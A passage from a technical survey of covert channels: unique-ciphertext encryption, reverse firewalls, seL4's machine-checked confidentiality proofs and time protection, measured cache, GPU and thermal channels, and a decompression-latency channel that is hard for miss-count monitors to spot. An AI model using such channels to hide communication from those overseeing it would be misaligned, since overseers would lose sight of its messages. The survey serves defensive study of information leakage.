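The receiving side must be able to detect whenever the signer breaks the rule. Telling an ElGamal signer to calculate *r* by a fixed recipe would not close the channel, because a signature made with a different *r* is just as valid. To close it, the scheme has to allow only one valid signature for each message.

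Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014), in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, applied this idea to encryption. They considered an attacker who secretly replaces the encryption program on many people's computers. Many schemes begin each encrypted message with an unencrypted random number, often 128 bits long. The replacement program can instead put an encrypted copy of the user's key there, which looks random to everyone except the attacker. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway also found a more general attack on schemes that make random choices and keep no memory between messages, and called the underlying problem "the danger of choice".

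One remedy is an encryption scheme with unique ciphertexts, in which only one ciphertext decrypts correctly for a given key, message and position in the conversation. If the replacement program's output always decrypts correctly, it must be identical to the honest program's output. The attacker then learns nothing from it, not even whether the replacement is running.

Without random numbers, though, sending the same message twice would normally produce the same encrypted text, and an eavesdropper would notice the repetition. In the scheme that Bellare and colleagues recommend, the sender and receiver avoid this by each keeping track of their place in the conversation, and they have to stay synchronized.

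The proof also assumes that the replacement's output always decrypts correctly. If occasional failures are allowed, the replacement can be designed to leak information through when it fails. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015), in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance*, argued that this seemingly harmless assumption severely limits the attacker, and that weakening it even slightly makes a critical difference.

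Unique outputs are harder to arrange for ordinary language, because someone has to fix one wording in advance for every fact the sender may report. This is practical for status codes and forms, but it removes most of the reason for using free text. With a language model, the operator can instead require the most probable token at every step and verify the output by recomputing it.

### Making the choice again

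A defender can also replace the sender's choice with another. Wartime censors did this by hand. In one well-known story from the Second World War, a US censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The recipient's reply, "is father dead or deceased?", suggested that the original wording carried a hidden message.

Hopper and colleagues acknowledge that a warden can destroy anything hidden in the messages by replacing each one with a fresh draw from the ordinary distribution. But they also proved that hidden messages can survive if the warden may make only limited changes, because the sender can add error correction. Light paraphrasing is therefore not guaranteed to remove them.

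*Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, by Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, developed this approach for cryptographic protocols. A reverse firewall sits between a user's computer and the outside world and modifies the messages that pass through. With some kinds of encryption, anyone can turn an encrypted message into a fresh random encryption of the same text without knowing the key. The firewall can use this to replace the computer's random choices with its own. The firewall resists leaks if even an attacker who designed the program on the user's computer cannot tell from the firewall's output whether that program or an honest one is running. The paper also gave a general method for converting any protocol into one with a firewall that stops leaks to eavesdroppers. *Guarding the Signal* (2025) applies reverse firewalls to secure messaging.

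Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz stress that the firewall is not a trusted party in the usual sense, because it holds none of the user's secrets and the protocol is secure without it if the user's computer is uncompromised. But if the computer is compromised, any proof that nothing leaks has to assume that the firewall works correctly. A user can reduce this dependence by placing several firewalls in a row, since only one of them has to work correctly.

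For the backup messages, a reverse firewall would accept any of the four wordings and send one picked at random. Its designer has to know that all four mean the same thing. In free text, a change of wording often changes the meaning slightly, and the firewall would need a way to decide which differences matter.

No firewall can stop a sender from leaking a secret through a choice that the message is meant to convey. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz give the example of a commitment scheme, in which a sender locks in a message and reveals it later. The receiver has to end up with the message the sender chose, so the sender can choose one that encodes a secret. The amount on Lampson's bill can leak a secret in the same way, unless the customer writes the bill.

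Neither the proof for unique ciphertexts nor the definition of a reverse firewall covers timing. Bellare and colleagues note that a replacement encryption program could leak a key by varying when it releases its output, even if every bit is correct. A reverse firewall can counter this by forwarding each of the computer's replies a fixed time after the message it answers. That time has to be long enough for the slowest reply, so most replies are delayed.

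## Machine-checked proofs: the seL4 kernel

A reverse firewall controls the messages that leave a computer, but two programs can also signal to each other through a computer they share. The operating system's kernel is responsible for preventing this. Lampson called the kernel the supervisor and had to assume it was trustworthy. For the seL4 kernel, researchers in Sydney have replaced much of that assumption with a proof.

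seL4 is a microkernel. It contains only what needs full control of the hardware, such as switching between programs, controlling access to memory and passing messages. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. A program can use an object, such as a page of memory, only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies the object and states what its holder may do with it.

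### The 2013 proof

In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that the kernel can enforce confidentiality between groups of programs. Their proof covers the 8,830 lines of C code that implement the kernel. An earlier machine-checked proof, for the commercial kernel INTEGRITY-178B, covered a hand-written description of the kernel, and only a careful informal argument connected that description to the code.

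People wrote the seL4 proof, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step. All of its reasoning passes through a small core of code, so a mistake in the logic is very unlikely. The work came in three stages:

| Stage | What it established | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness (2009) | The C code does only what the kernel's specification allows | About 25 person-years |
| Integrity (2011) | A program can change only what its capabilities let it change | 10 person-months |
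| Confidentiality (2013) | A group of programs can learn only what the policy lets it learn | About 51 person-months |

The third stage took less work than the first because Murray and colleagues reasoned about the specification, which has 4,970 lines, and then used the first stage to extend the result to the C code. Refinement does not normally preserve confidentiality, so they first had to remove every open choice in the specification whose outcome a program could observe. This took about 23 of the 51 person-months. In several cases the C code made such a choice based on kernel memory that the specification left out, and each case was a potential storage channel.

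The theorem applies to a system divided into partitions, each with its own programs, memory and kernel objects. An initial program creates the partitions, hands out the capabilities and then destroys itself. A set of rules derives the information-flow policy from those capabilities. For example, if partition 2 can read a page that partition 1 can write, information may flow from 1 to 2 but not back. The attacker controls all the programs in all the partitions and knows the kernel's code.

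Murray and colleagues proved a form of intransitive noninterference called nonleakage. Take any two states that the system can reach, and let Low be one of the partitions. Suppose the two states agree on three things:

- the scheduler's own data, such as whose turn it is
- the contents of Low
- the contents of every partition that could pass information to Low during the next *n* steps, directly or through others.

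Nonleakage requires that if Low's contents start out the same in two runs, they are still the same after *n* steps, however much High's contents differed at the start. It therefore covers secrets that are already in memory, which purging does not. Unlike purging, it allows Low to detect that High has had a turn, but seL4 gives partitions their turns on a fixed timetable that need not be secret.

The proof uses an unwinding condition, which reduces the problem to single steps. If the running partition is not allowed to send information to Low, the integrity theorem already guarantees that it changes nothing in Low. If it is allowed to, the proof must show that the kernel passes on only information the running partition was allowed to reveal. A third argument shows that no partition can influence the scheduler, which could otherwise relay information between any two partitions.

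### Channels that the proof exposed

The only substantial change to the C code was a new scheduler. But the proof also uncovered features that leak information between partitions, which Murray and colleagues excluded by restricting how a system may be set up.

The way seL4 destroys objects created a leak that surprised even people who had worked on the kernel for years. The kernel destroys an object when the last capability for it is deleted. Suppose High and Low each hold a capability for the same object, and Low deletes its own. The kernel then destroys the object only if High has already deleted its copy, so High can send a bit by keeping or deleting that copy. To close this channel, the initial program puts a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary into a container that no partition can open, so Low's copy is never the last. This also means that partitions can't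 remove a communication link once it exists.

Interrupts, the signals devices send when they need attention, caused another leak because the kernel does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. A secure configuration therefore turns off every interrupt except the timer's, so device drivers have to check their devices repeatedly instead.

Some kinds of message also carry information from the receiver back to the sender. With seL4's synchronous messages, the sender waits until the receiver is ready, and so learns when that happens. The policy therefore counts any such link as two-way. For one-way communication, partitions can use shared memory or asynchronous notifications, where the sender never waits. The kernel still has to examine the receiver's state to deliver a notification, so Murray and colleagues had to prove that the sender sees the same result whatever that state is,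 which was among the hardest parts of the work.

The strongest restriction is on direct memory access, which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor. Such a device could bypass the kernel's protection, so the proof assumes that no device uses direct memory access. Some computers have hardware that confines devices to certain areas of memory, but according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions takes this hardware into account.

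These restrictions are common in kernels built to separate partitions. Within a partition, programs can still create threads, allocate memory and exchange messages freely, and a modified version of Linux can run there with its applications.

### A fixed timetable and a late switch

seL4's original scheduler leaked information through its choice of which program to run next. The new one gives each partition a turn of fixed length in a fixed order, and leaves the processor idle if a partition has nothing to do. This is the kind of fixed share that Proctor and Neumann recommended, with the waste they accepted.

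However, a partition can overrun its turn. The kernel ignores interrupts while handling a system call, which is a program's request to the kernel. If High makes a long call just before its turn ends, the kernel handles the timer interrupt only when the call finishes or reaches a point where it can pause. The next partition then starts late. High can send a 1 by making such a call and a 0 by not making one, and Low can read the bit by checking a clock.

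Murray and colleagues knew about this leak. They mention two remedies: forbidding system calls altogether, or refusing them near the end of a turn. The second would close the channel completely if the refusals began early enough for the slowest possible call to finish before the turn ends. They implemented neither, because the right balance between speed and leakage depends on where the system is used.

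The leak does not contradict the theorem, because the system description has no clock and represents time only as a series of timer ticks. At first this caused a problem, because a long call checks for ticks more often than a short one, and the number of checks seemed to be visible to other partitions. In fact, no other partition can see anything until its own turn. Murray and colleagues therefore merged everything a partition does between two ticks into a single step that always ends at the next tick. This description can't represent a late start or a slow memory access, so the theorem does not cover timing channels.

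### Where the description stops

In 2013 the proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code and the hardware were all correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe how automatic tools removed the first assumption by comparing the compiled program with the C code. This works on some types of processor. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the current position:

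| Assumption in 2013 | Current position |
|---|---|
| The compiler and linker translate the C code correctly | Proved for some processor types |
| The kernel's assembly code, then 450 lines, is correct | Still an assumption, for about 340 lines on Arm processors |
| The code that starts the kernel is correct | Still an assumption, for about 1,200 lines |
| The hardware behaves as described | Still an assumption |

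The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware description includes every way the hardware can carry information, but the developers write, "We know this not to be the case." The proof is still valid, but this gap limits what it covers.

Murray and colleagues give an example that involves no timing. Suppose someone adapts seL4 to a new processor with extra registers, which are small stores inside the processor. The kernel never uses them and, by mistake, does not clear them when it switches partitions. High can leave a message there for Low to read. The proof might still succeed, because these registers appear in neither the kernel nor its description.

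The kernel's record also suggests that problems are most likely in the parts the proof does not cover. The seL4 project reports no functional defects in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, but in that time it has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in its assumptions about hardware and compilers. Users can also make mistakes that the proof does not cover. The confidentiality proof applies between the scheduler's partitions, so it does not protect two programs in the same partition from each other.

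### Time protection

The most important hardware missing from the description is the processor's cache, which keeps copies of recently used data. A program gets the same data whether or not it is in the cache, but gets it faster if it is. Two programs can use this difference as a timing channel even if they share no memory:

1. Low reads enough of its own data to fill the cache.
2. High runs, and its memory accesses push some of Low's data out.
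3. Low reads its data again and times each access. The slow ones show which parts of the cache High used.

High and Low access only their own memory, so memory protection is never triggered. Other parts of a processor also keep traces of past activity. One example is the branch predictor, which predicts which instructions a program will run next.

In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) proposed that the kernel should control this hidden state as strictly as it controls memory. For every piece of hardware that partitions share, the kernel would either give each partition a separate part or reset the hardware between turns. They built this into an experimental version of seL4.

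The smallest caches and the branch predictors belong to a single processor core, and partitions use them in turn. The kernel can't divide them, so it has to flush them (return them to a fixed state) each time it switches partitions.

**Page colouring.** Larger caches would take too long to flush, and several cores may be using them at once. The kernel divides these caches by choosing which memory each partition gets. An address determines which part of the cache its data can occupy, and all the data in one page of memory goes to the same part, called the page's colour. If High has only red pages and Low has only blue ones, neither can push the other's data out. A cache of size *S* that can hold *w* lines in each of its sets has this many colours, where *P* is the size of a page:

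*number of colours = S / (w × P)*

For example, a 2-megabyte cache with 16 lines per set and 4-kilobyte pages has 32 colours. A 32-kilobyte cache with 8 lines per set has only one, which is one reason the smallest caches need flushing.

Programs can still leak information through the kernel after their memory is coloured, because they all call it. If High makes a system call, the kernel code for that call enters the cache, and the same call then runs faster for Low. Each partition therefore gets its own clone of the kernel, in memory of its own colour. A small amount of kernel data has to remain shared, and the kernel must access it in a way that does not depend on what the partitions have done.

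Flushing a cache can itself leak information, because the processor must first write any changed data back to memory, which takes longer if High has changed more. The kernel therefore pads each flush by waiting until a fixed time has passed since the end of High's turn. This time has to cover the slowest possible flush and the longest delay that a late system call can cause, so padding also closes the overrun channel.

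High could start a device operation that finishes during Low's turn, and the resulting interrupt would disturb Low. To prevent this, the kernel accepts only the timer's interrupts and those that belong to the running partition.

These steps work only if the processor lets the kernel reset everything that needs resetting. Ge and colleagues found that the x86 and Arm processors they tested did not, so some channels remained open.

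### A change of mind about timing

Murray and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the absence of timing channels "is not fully enforceable" on modern commodity hardware, and that people could at best expect to reduce the channels' bandwidth. Proving their absence also looked infeasible, because manufacturers do not specify how long each instruction takes, and the time can vary enormously with the state of the hardware.

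Two members of that team, Klein and Murray, later took a more optimistic view. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019) argued that a proof needs to establish only what the time of each step depends on, not how long the step takes. The paper treats that time as an unknown function of the hardware's state, assuming only that the same state always gives the same time. If no secret can reach the parts of the state that affect Low's next step, then no secret can affect how long that step takes.

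They considered three kinds of step that Low might observe:

- **An ordinary instruction.** Its time depends on the parts of the caches that hold the instruction and its data. These parts are either in Low's own colours or in caches that the kernel flushed before Low's turn.
- **A system call.** Its time also depends on the kernel's code and data. Low has its own copy of most of these, and the kernel accesses the shared remainder in the same way every time.
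- **A switch between partitions.** Padding makes this take a constant time.

This turns a question about time into one about which program can affect which piece of hardware state, so in principle the methods used for storage channels apply. The two papers do not directly contradict each other, because the first is about hardware that people can buy and the second is about hardware that meets a list of requirements. But the second paper no longer treats timing as too complicated for a proof.

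### Not knowing the order of memory accesses

This plan was harder to carry out than the argument suggests. Buckley and colleagues found that the proof still has to deal with the order in which the kernel accesses memory, because the order affects what ends up in the cache. Nobody knows that order exactly, since both the compiler and the processor can rearrange memory accesses. Buckley and colleagues call this the unknown-trace problem. The 2013 solution, removing all noticeable choices from the specification, can't be used here because manufacturers deliberately leave these details open.

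The proof replaces the exact sequence of reads, writes and flushes with a set of touched addresses, which contains every location the kernel might access. The set can be larger than necessary, for example by including a whole table when the kernel reads only one entry. The proof covers every possible sequence of reads, writes and flushes within the set. If the set is {1, 2}, it covers reading 1 and then writing 2, writing 2 and then reading 1, and any longer combination. The true sequence is one of these, so the proof works without identifying it.

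For this to work, the set must stay inside the running partition's share of memory. The overestimate is then harmless because the extra addresses also belong to that partition. The set must also be complete. To enforce this, Buckley and colleagues change the specification so that accessing any address outside the set counts as a failure. The functional-correctness proof already has to show that the kernel never fails, so repairing that proof for the changed specification would also show that the set is complete.

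They then add the hidden hardware state to the description in a separate layer. It has three parts:

| Part | How a secret can enter | How the kernel keeps it from Low |
|---|---|---|
| On-core state | Anything High does can change it | The kernel flushes it before Low's turn |
| Larger caches | High's accesses change High's colours | Low can't observe High's colours |
| The clock | A flush or system call can take longer | The kernel pads the switch to a fixed time |

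Buckley and colleagues prove that the state Low can observe during its turn contains no secrets, so they do not need to describe how Low would measure that state.

Isabelle/HOL has checked the main theorem, which applies only to kernels that have been proved confidential with the touched-address set included, keep that set within the running partition, and perform the switch correctly. seL4 had not yet been proved to meet these conditions.

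### What the hardware must guarantee

The theorem also depends on a contract between the hardware and the kernel. The usual contract, the processor's instruction set, says what each instruction does but not how long it takes. The new one does not give times either, but it restricts what they may depend on:

- The kernel must be able to flush or divide every piece of state that can affect timing.
- A flush must always leave the same state behind and must have a known maximum duration.
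- The time to access an address in a shared cache may depend only on addresses that compete for the same space.
- The order in which the processor carries out memory accesses may depend only on state that the running partition can already observe.
- The kernel must be able to wait until an exact time.

Checking designs against these requirements exposed a mistake. Ge and colleagues had tried to put the cache into a known state by reading all the shared kernel data at every switch. Buckley and colleagues found this unreliable because the result depends on the rule the cache uses to choose which data to discard, which manufacturers generally don't publish. Without knowing that rule, no sequence of ordinary reads and writes can be relied on, so the hardware needs a flush instruction. For seL4 itself, Buckley and colleagues reduced the shared data to a small amount that the kernel always accesses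 in the same order.

*Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) describes fence.t, an instruction that meets the requirements for on-core state. It runs on CVA6, an open-source RISC-V processor core. It clears all the hidden state on the core and then waits, so that the switch takes the same time whatever happened before. Buckley and colleagues report that it needs 0.4% more silicon and adds no delay beyond that of flushing the first-level data cache. *fence.t.s* (2024) extends the idea to a faster kind of core that executes instructions out of order.

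Even with such hardware, the 2023 theorem covers only a single core that can't run two threads at the same time. On a multicore processor, High could signal by using more or less of the connection to memory while Low measures how much is left. Heiser and colleagues note that no mainstream hardware can fully prevent this. Intel's hardware can limit each core's share, but only approximately. The theorem also doesn't cover signals through heat, power draw or sound.

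The theorem also requires that no communication be permitted between partitions. The 2013 proof allows one-way links, but these are harder to secure when timing is considered. When Low sends High a notification, the kernel writes to High's memory, and the time this takes depends on what High has left in the cache. Low therefore learns something about High by sending the notification. Padding the call would not be enough, because the kernel's accesses to High's data also leave traces in the on-core caches.

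### Progress by 2026

The storage-channel proof applied to 32-bit Arm in 2013, and researchers have since extended it to 64-bit RISC-V. Heiser (2026) expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm by mid-2026, and *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the verification company Proofcraft has completed it. Multicore verification was still in progress in July 2026, according to Sillitoe's *Resurrecting seL4’s WCET Analysis* (2026).

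Time protection has progressed more slowly, partly because its funding lapsed. According to Trustworthy Systems' project page, *Time Protection*, work stopped when its Australian grant ended and restarted in 2025 with funding from the German government's Cyberagentur.

The original plan also failed. Sison (2026) explains in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that many of seL4's existing proofs rely on showing that some piece of kernel code changes nothing. Recording touched addresses broke such proofs because it changes the described state every time the kernel looks something up, even if the kernel itself changes nothing. seL4's proofs run to well over a million lines. After the team had repaired some of them, more than 685 breakages remained, with an unknown number still to come at the lower levels.

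Under the new plan, the set of permitted addresses stays fixed, and the team must prove that the kernel's references to objects never point outside it, rather than record each access. In September 2026 the team was still working on this proof for the specification. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4’s Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, studied how to extend the result to the C code. There is therefore still no complete proof that seL4 prevents timing channels, even for fully separate partitions on one core.

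Researchers have also begun building one-way communication that would not leak through timing. If Low writes to a shared area of memory and High reads it, High's reads may push other data out of the cache, which Low can detect later. Sison reports that a student, Varun Sethu, tested several alternatives on seL4. Copying the data between separate areas during a switch closes the channel but adds about 19–34% overhead per page. Setting cache colours aside for shared memory wastes space, because a typical Arm board has only 16. Clearing the shared area by reading other data into the cache still leaks if the area is too large.

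New hardware could make this easier. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes Cheshire, a RISC-V platform that combines fence.t with a large cache. The cache's partitions can vary in size, and the kernel can flush each one separately. In September 2026 the team was still adding the padding that such a flush needs.

Sison notes that the x86 and Arm processors in the earlier tests could not flush many kinds of on-core state, and that x86 could not flush its smallest cache without flushing all the others too. A RISC-V task group is considering fence.t for the official instruction set. Until the big manufacturers provide something similar, the 2013 judgement about commodity hardware still holds.

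Someone also has to show that a real processor meets the contract. Trustworthy Systems says that PlanV, a company in Munich, will verify the hardware implementation of fence.t. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a complete processor design meets a contract about what may influence timing. The method is aimed at encryption code that must run in constant time, and time protection needs a different contract, but a similar proof could replace part of seL4's current assumptions. The padding also requires a trustworthy figure for the longest time a switch can take. Sillitoe is reviving an older analysis of seL4's worst-case running times, which could help provide one.

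## Laboratory measurements of shared hardware

Nobody has proved that a complete commercial processor meets the contract that time protection needs, so most of the evidence about timing channels comes from experiments. Researchers write the two programs in Lampson's story, run them on a real machine and check whether any information passes between them.

If the receiver recovers random data that the sender chose, the machine has a channel. The measured rate is a lower limit on the channel's capacity, because a better encoding might carry more. If the receiver recovers nothing, the experiment shows only that this sender and receiver failed on this machine. Another pair that uses a different part of the hardware might succeed.

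### Measuring a channel

The usual method, called prime and probe, is the cache attack that time protection is designed to stop, in which Low times its own accesses after High has displaced some of its data. In the simplest encoding, High sends the number *s* by touching *s* lines of the cache, each of which holds a small block of data. Low then finds *s* of its own lines missing, and its total time rises by:

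*s × (time of a slow access − time of a fast access)*

On the RISC-V core used to test fence.t, for example, Low could infer from a total of 85,000 clock cycles that High had probably sent a number between 170 and 180. Low can probe other parts of the processor in the same way, using jumps instead of reads for the instruction cache and a series of branches for the branch predictor.

To measure the channel, the experimenter has High send a long random sequence of symbols and records Low's timing for each one. The experimenter then uses the distribution of timings for each symbol to estimate the mutual information between symbols and timings.

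The estimate of mutual information is almost never exactly zero, even when there is no channel, because a finite sample contains some accidental correlation. Ge and colleagues therefore compare it with a shuffled baseline. They randomly reassign the timings to the symbols, which destroys any real connection between them, and estimate the mutual information again. From 100 shuffles, they calculate a threshold that an estimate would exceed by chance only about 5% of the time. An estimate above the threshold indicates a leak. They describe an estimate at or below it as containing no evidence of a leak, which is a weaker claim than saying that there is no leak.

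### Time protection on x86 and Arm

Ge and colleagues tested their experimental version of seL4 on an Intel Haswell (x86) processor and an Arm Cortex-A9. The sender and receiver took turns on one core. The table gives the estimated leak in millibits (thousandths of a bit) per symbol, with the threshold in brackets.

| Hardware used | x86, unprotected | x86, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
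|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Address-translation cache | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch predictor: targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch predictor: history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

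Every hardware component tested carried information when unprotected. With time protection, ten of the twelve results were within the threshold for an apparent channel that noise alone could produce. Some of these thresholds were as high as 50 or 70 millibits, so the test may miss a small real channel.

The two exceptions were both on x86. Since the kernel could not flush only the first-level instruction cache, it tried to displace the contents by jumping through a block of code of the same size, which left a very small leak. The leak through the second-level cache was much larger, even though colouring should have closed it. Ge and colleagues suspected the data prefetcher, which loads data a program is likely to need next. Turning the prefetcher off reduced the leak to 6.4 millibits, still above that test's threshold of 4.1.

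Another experiment tested the channel through the kernel's own code. High sent one of four symbols by making one of three system calls or doing nothing, and Low looked for the traces each call left in the cache. Colouring the programs' memory without cloning the kernel left a channel of 0.79 bits per symbol, or 395 bits per second at one symbol every 2 milliseconds. Cloning the kernel reduced the channel to 0.6 millibits per symbol.

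Ge and colleagues treat anything below 1 millibit as closed or negligible, but whether such a leak is negligible depends on the secret. At 500 symbols a second, 0.6 millibits per symbol is 0.3 bits per second. If the estimate reflects a real leak, a Trojan with a good enough code could send Millen's 512-bit key in about half an hour. At the same symbol rate, the 50.5 millibits left in the second-level cache could carry the key in about 20 seconds.

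Colouring also stopped a known side-channel attack. One program monitored the last-level cache while another, on a separate core, decrypted a file with GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. Without colouring, the monitoring program could detect each time the decryption routine squared a number, and the gaps between squarings revealed the bits of the secret key. With colouring, it could no longer detect any of the other program's cache activity.

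The protection had a fairly small effect on performance. Switching between partitions took about 30 microseconds on both processors before padding, compared with 271 on x86 and 414 on Arm for flushing every cache. Four test programs, each given half the cache and run with padded switches, ranged from 5.5% slower to 2% faster than on an unprotected system. The speedup came from preventing an attacking program from displacing the test program's data. Sending a message between programs took 13–15% longer on Arm, mostly because supporting several kernels ruled out an efficient way of mapping the kernel's memory.

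### Finding what a reset missed

The RISC-V experiments show how easily a defence can miss a leak. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* compares several ways of clearing the CVA6 core between partitions. The table gives the results for one version of the core's first-level data cache, with each result based on a million symbols.

| Defence | Leak (millibits per symbol) | Threshold |
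|---|---|---|
| None | 1,629 | 0.5 |
| Software only, using existing instructions | 1,165 | 0.5 |
| Flush of the caches and branch predictors | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| The same flush, plus other parts found by hand | 248.4 | 10.0 |
| Reset of everything not explicitly exempted | 21.9 | 27.8 |

Without a defence, two programs taking turns of 1 millisecond could leak a 256-bit key in less than a third of a second. The software defence did little because the cache discards pseudo-randomly selected lines, so the kernel can't guarantee that everything is displaced.

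Flushing the caches and branch predictors removed most of the leak. The rest came from smaller components, including the generator of those pseudo-random choices and the circuits that decide which memory request goes first. The researchers added these to the flush, but a channel still appeared in some runs and not in others, depending on the hardware's starting state. An experimenter who measured only the runs without a channel would have reported that it was closed. A simulation of the core's internal design showed that the flush signal reached components at different times, so information could pass from one that had not yet been cleared to one that had.

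The final version of fence.t clears everything on the core except the state that programs are supposed to keep, such as their registers, so no one has to list every component that might leak. In tests on five parts of the core, with two types of data cache, nine of the ten results were within their thresholds. The tenth was 13.5 millibits, above its threshold of 13.4. If each test has a 5% chance of exceeding its threshold when nothing leaks, ten independent tests will produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of a leak.

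The tests also confirmed that padding was needed, because without it the varying length of the flush created a channel of almost 8 bits per switch, the most the test's encoding could carry. Padding removed the channel. On a 1-gigahertz processor that switches a thousand times a second, the full defence would take about 2% of the running time.

Buckley and colleagues used the same core to test their simplified version of time protection. With a shared kernel, High could send 9.6 millibits per symbol by making or not making a system call. Separate kernels reduced this to 0.1 millibits, equal to the threshold. The researchers had found the mistake in the earlier handling of shared kernel data by reasoning about it for a proof, not by measuring.

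A program can also search for channels that nobody has thought to test. *AutoCC* (Orenes-Vera et al., 2023) takes two copies of a hardware design and gives each a different history. Once the spy program starts, both copies receive identical inputs, and a verification tool searches for any sequence of events that makes their outputs differ. This applies the two-copy method from information-flow proofs to circuits. In CVA6, the search found a flaw that left valid data in the cache after a flush. The CVA6 developers have since accepted fixes for the problems it exposed.

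This kind of search needs the chip's design files, which Intel and Arm don't publish for their processors. It also gets exponentially harder as the design grows or the sequences get longer. If the tool stops after a fixed number of clock cycles without finding a difference, a longer sequence might still produce one.

### New processor features

Commercial RISC-V processors leak in many of the ways already known to researchers. In *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors*, Austa, Mühlberg and Dricot (2025) tested three of them for 88 known patterns of cache leakage. Each pattern has three steps: put a cache line into a known state, change that state, and time an operation that depends on it. The processors showed 64, 70 and 77 of the patterns. Fifty-eight appeared on all three processors, and six appeared on none. Austa and colleagues counted measurable timing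 differences and did not test whether an attacker could use each one against a real program. They also suspected that some of the extra patterns on the processor with 77 were false positives.

The processor with 70 patterns, the T-Head C910, lets ordinary programs flush cache lines, which gives an attacker more ways to create and observe timing differences. Intel added an instruction that moves a line to a more distant cache. In *Demoting Security via Exploitation of Cache Demote Operation* (2025), researchers used it to send data between two programs running at the same time on one core. At the channel's highest capacity, 0.018% of bits were wrong, without error correction.

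Defences can also create channels when a designer combines them. Ramkrishnan, McCamant and Zhai (2025), in *Shield Bash*, studied two that work separately:

- One hides whether another core has put a line in the shared cache, by delaying fast replies so that they look like slow ones.
- The other protects a line that another core holds while the processor is still guessing which instructions it will need. It puts off the access and repeats it once the guess proves right.

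With both in place, an access to a line that another core holds is delayed and then has to be repeated. In simulation, the receiver waited 364 cycles if the sender had loaded the line and 205 if it had not. Ramkrishnan and colleagues also ran the channel on a real Intel Xeon processor, where it carried about 6 kilobytes per second with 0.3% of bits wrong. The Xeon lacks the delaying defence, so the programs imitated it with a delay loop. The experiment shows how fast such a channel could be, but it does not reveal a leak in the Xeon as sold. Ramkrishnan and colleagues propose two repairs, and the one with the lower overhead slowed test programs by less than 3% on average.

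Even a well-studied resource such as a shared cache may carry data faster than the standard attack, prime and probe, suggests. *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (2026) examines a shared cache that stores lines in compressed form to save space. A channel based on the extra time needed to decompress a line reached 2,887 kilobits per second, against 220 for prime and probe, with fewer than 1% of bits wrong in each case. It also caused fewer than one shared-cache miss for every two bits sent, while prime and probe caused about 53 per bit. A monitor that looks for unusual numbers of cache misses would therefore have much less evidence of the channel.

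### Graphics processors

Most large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which several customers may share. Measurements published in late 2026 showed channels at three levels of separation.

The fastest channel is between programs that run on the same GPU cores. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) reports peak rates of 20, 27 and 44 megabits per second on Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100, with fewer than 1% of bits wrong. Each rate is the total for many sender-receiver pairs working in parallel, one pair in each group of cores. The H100, the newest of the three chips, had the highest rate partly because each pair sent bits faster.

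Nvidia also lets an operator divide one GPU into isolated partitions with their own cores and memory. In *PAGE404* (2026), two programs in different partitions communicated through the hardware that decides when to move data between main memory and the GPU. This hardware counts accesses to the data, and the partitions share its counters. The channel carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% of bits wrong, or 15,500 with about 5% wrong.

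Giving each customer a whole GPU does not necessarily prevent leaks either. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) sent 20 bits per second between two GPUs in one server, with almost no errors. The GPUs had no direct link, and neither program could read the other's data. The sender wrote to many different pages of the server's main memory to signal a 1 and stayed idle to signal a 0. The receiver repeatedly read its own area of main memory and timed the reads.

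Part of the cause was a security feature called an IOMMU, which servers use to confine each device to the memory it may use. The IOMMU looks up addresses in tables stored in main memory, so writing to many pages causes many lookups, which compete with the receiver's reads. Song and colleagues held the sender's data rate at 4 gigabytes per second and varied only how widely it spread the data in memory. Spreading the data over a large area delayed the receiver's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while reusing a small area had almost no effect. The signal disappeared when they turned off address translation in the IOMMU and returned when they turned it back on.

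Placing customers on GPUs whose traffic goes through different memory controllers is a better defence than turning off the IOMMU, which would let devices bypass memory protection. With separate controllers, the sender changed the receiver's timings by less than a nanosecond.

The slowest of these three channels would leak a 512-bit key in about 26 seconds. The same effect also works as a side channel that can reveal the length of a language model's reply, but the signal was too weak to use in a test with a production model-serving system that moved data in short bursts. This limits the attack that Song and colleagues tried, but a cooperating sender could choose to move its data steadily.

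### Heat and radio

All these channels require the sender and receiver to share a machine. Other covert channels work between unconnected computers, using physical effects that no description of the software includes.

In *BitWhisper* (2015), Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University sent data between two desktop computers as heat. One computer ran a heavy workload to heat up, and the other detected the change with its built-in temperature sensors. The channel worked with the computers up to 40 centimetres apart and carried 1 to 8 bits an hour. At that rate, Millen's key would take about three days to three weeks to send.

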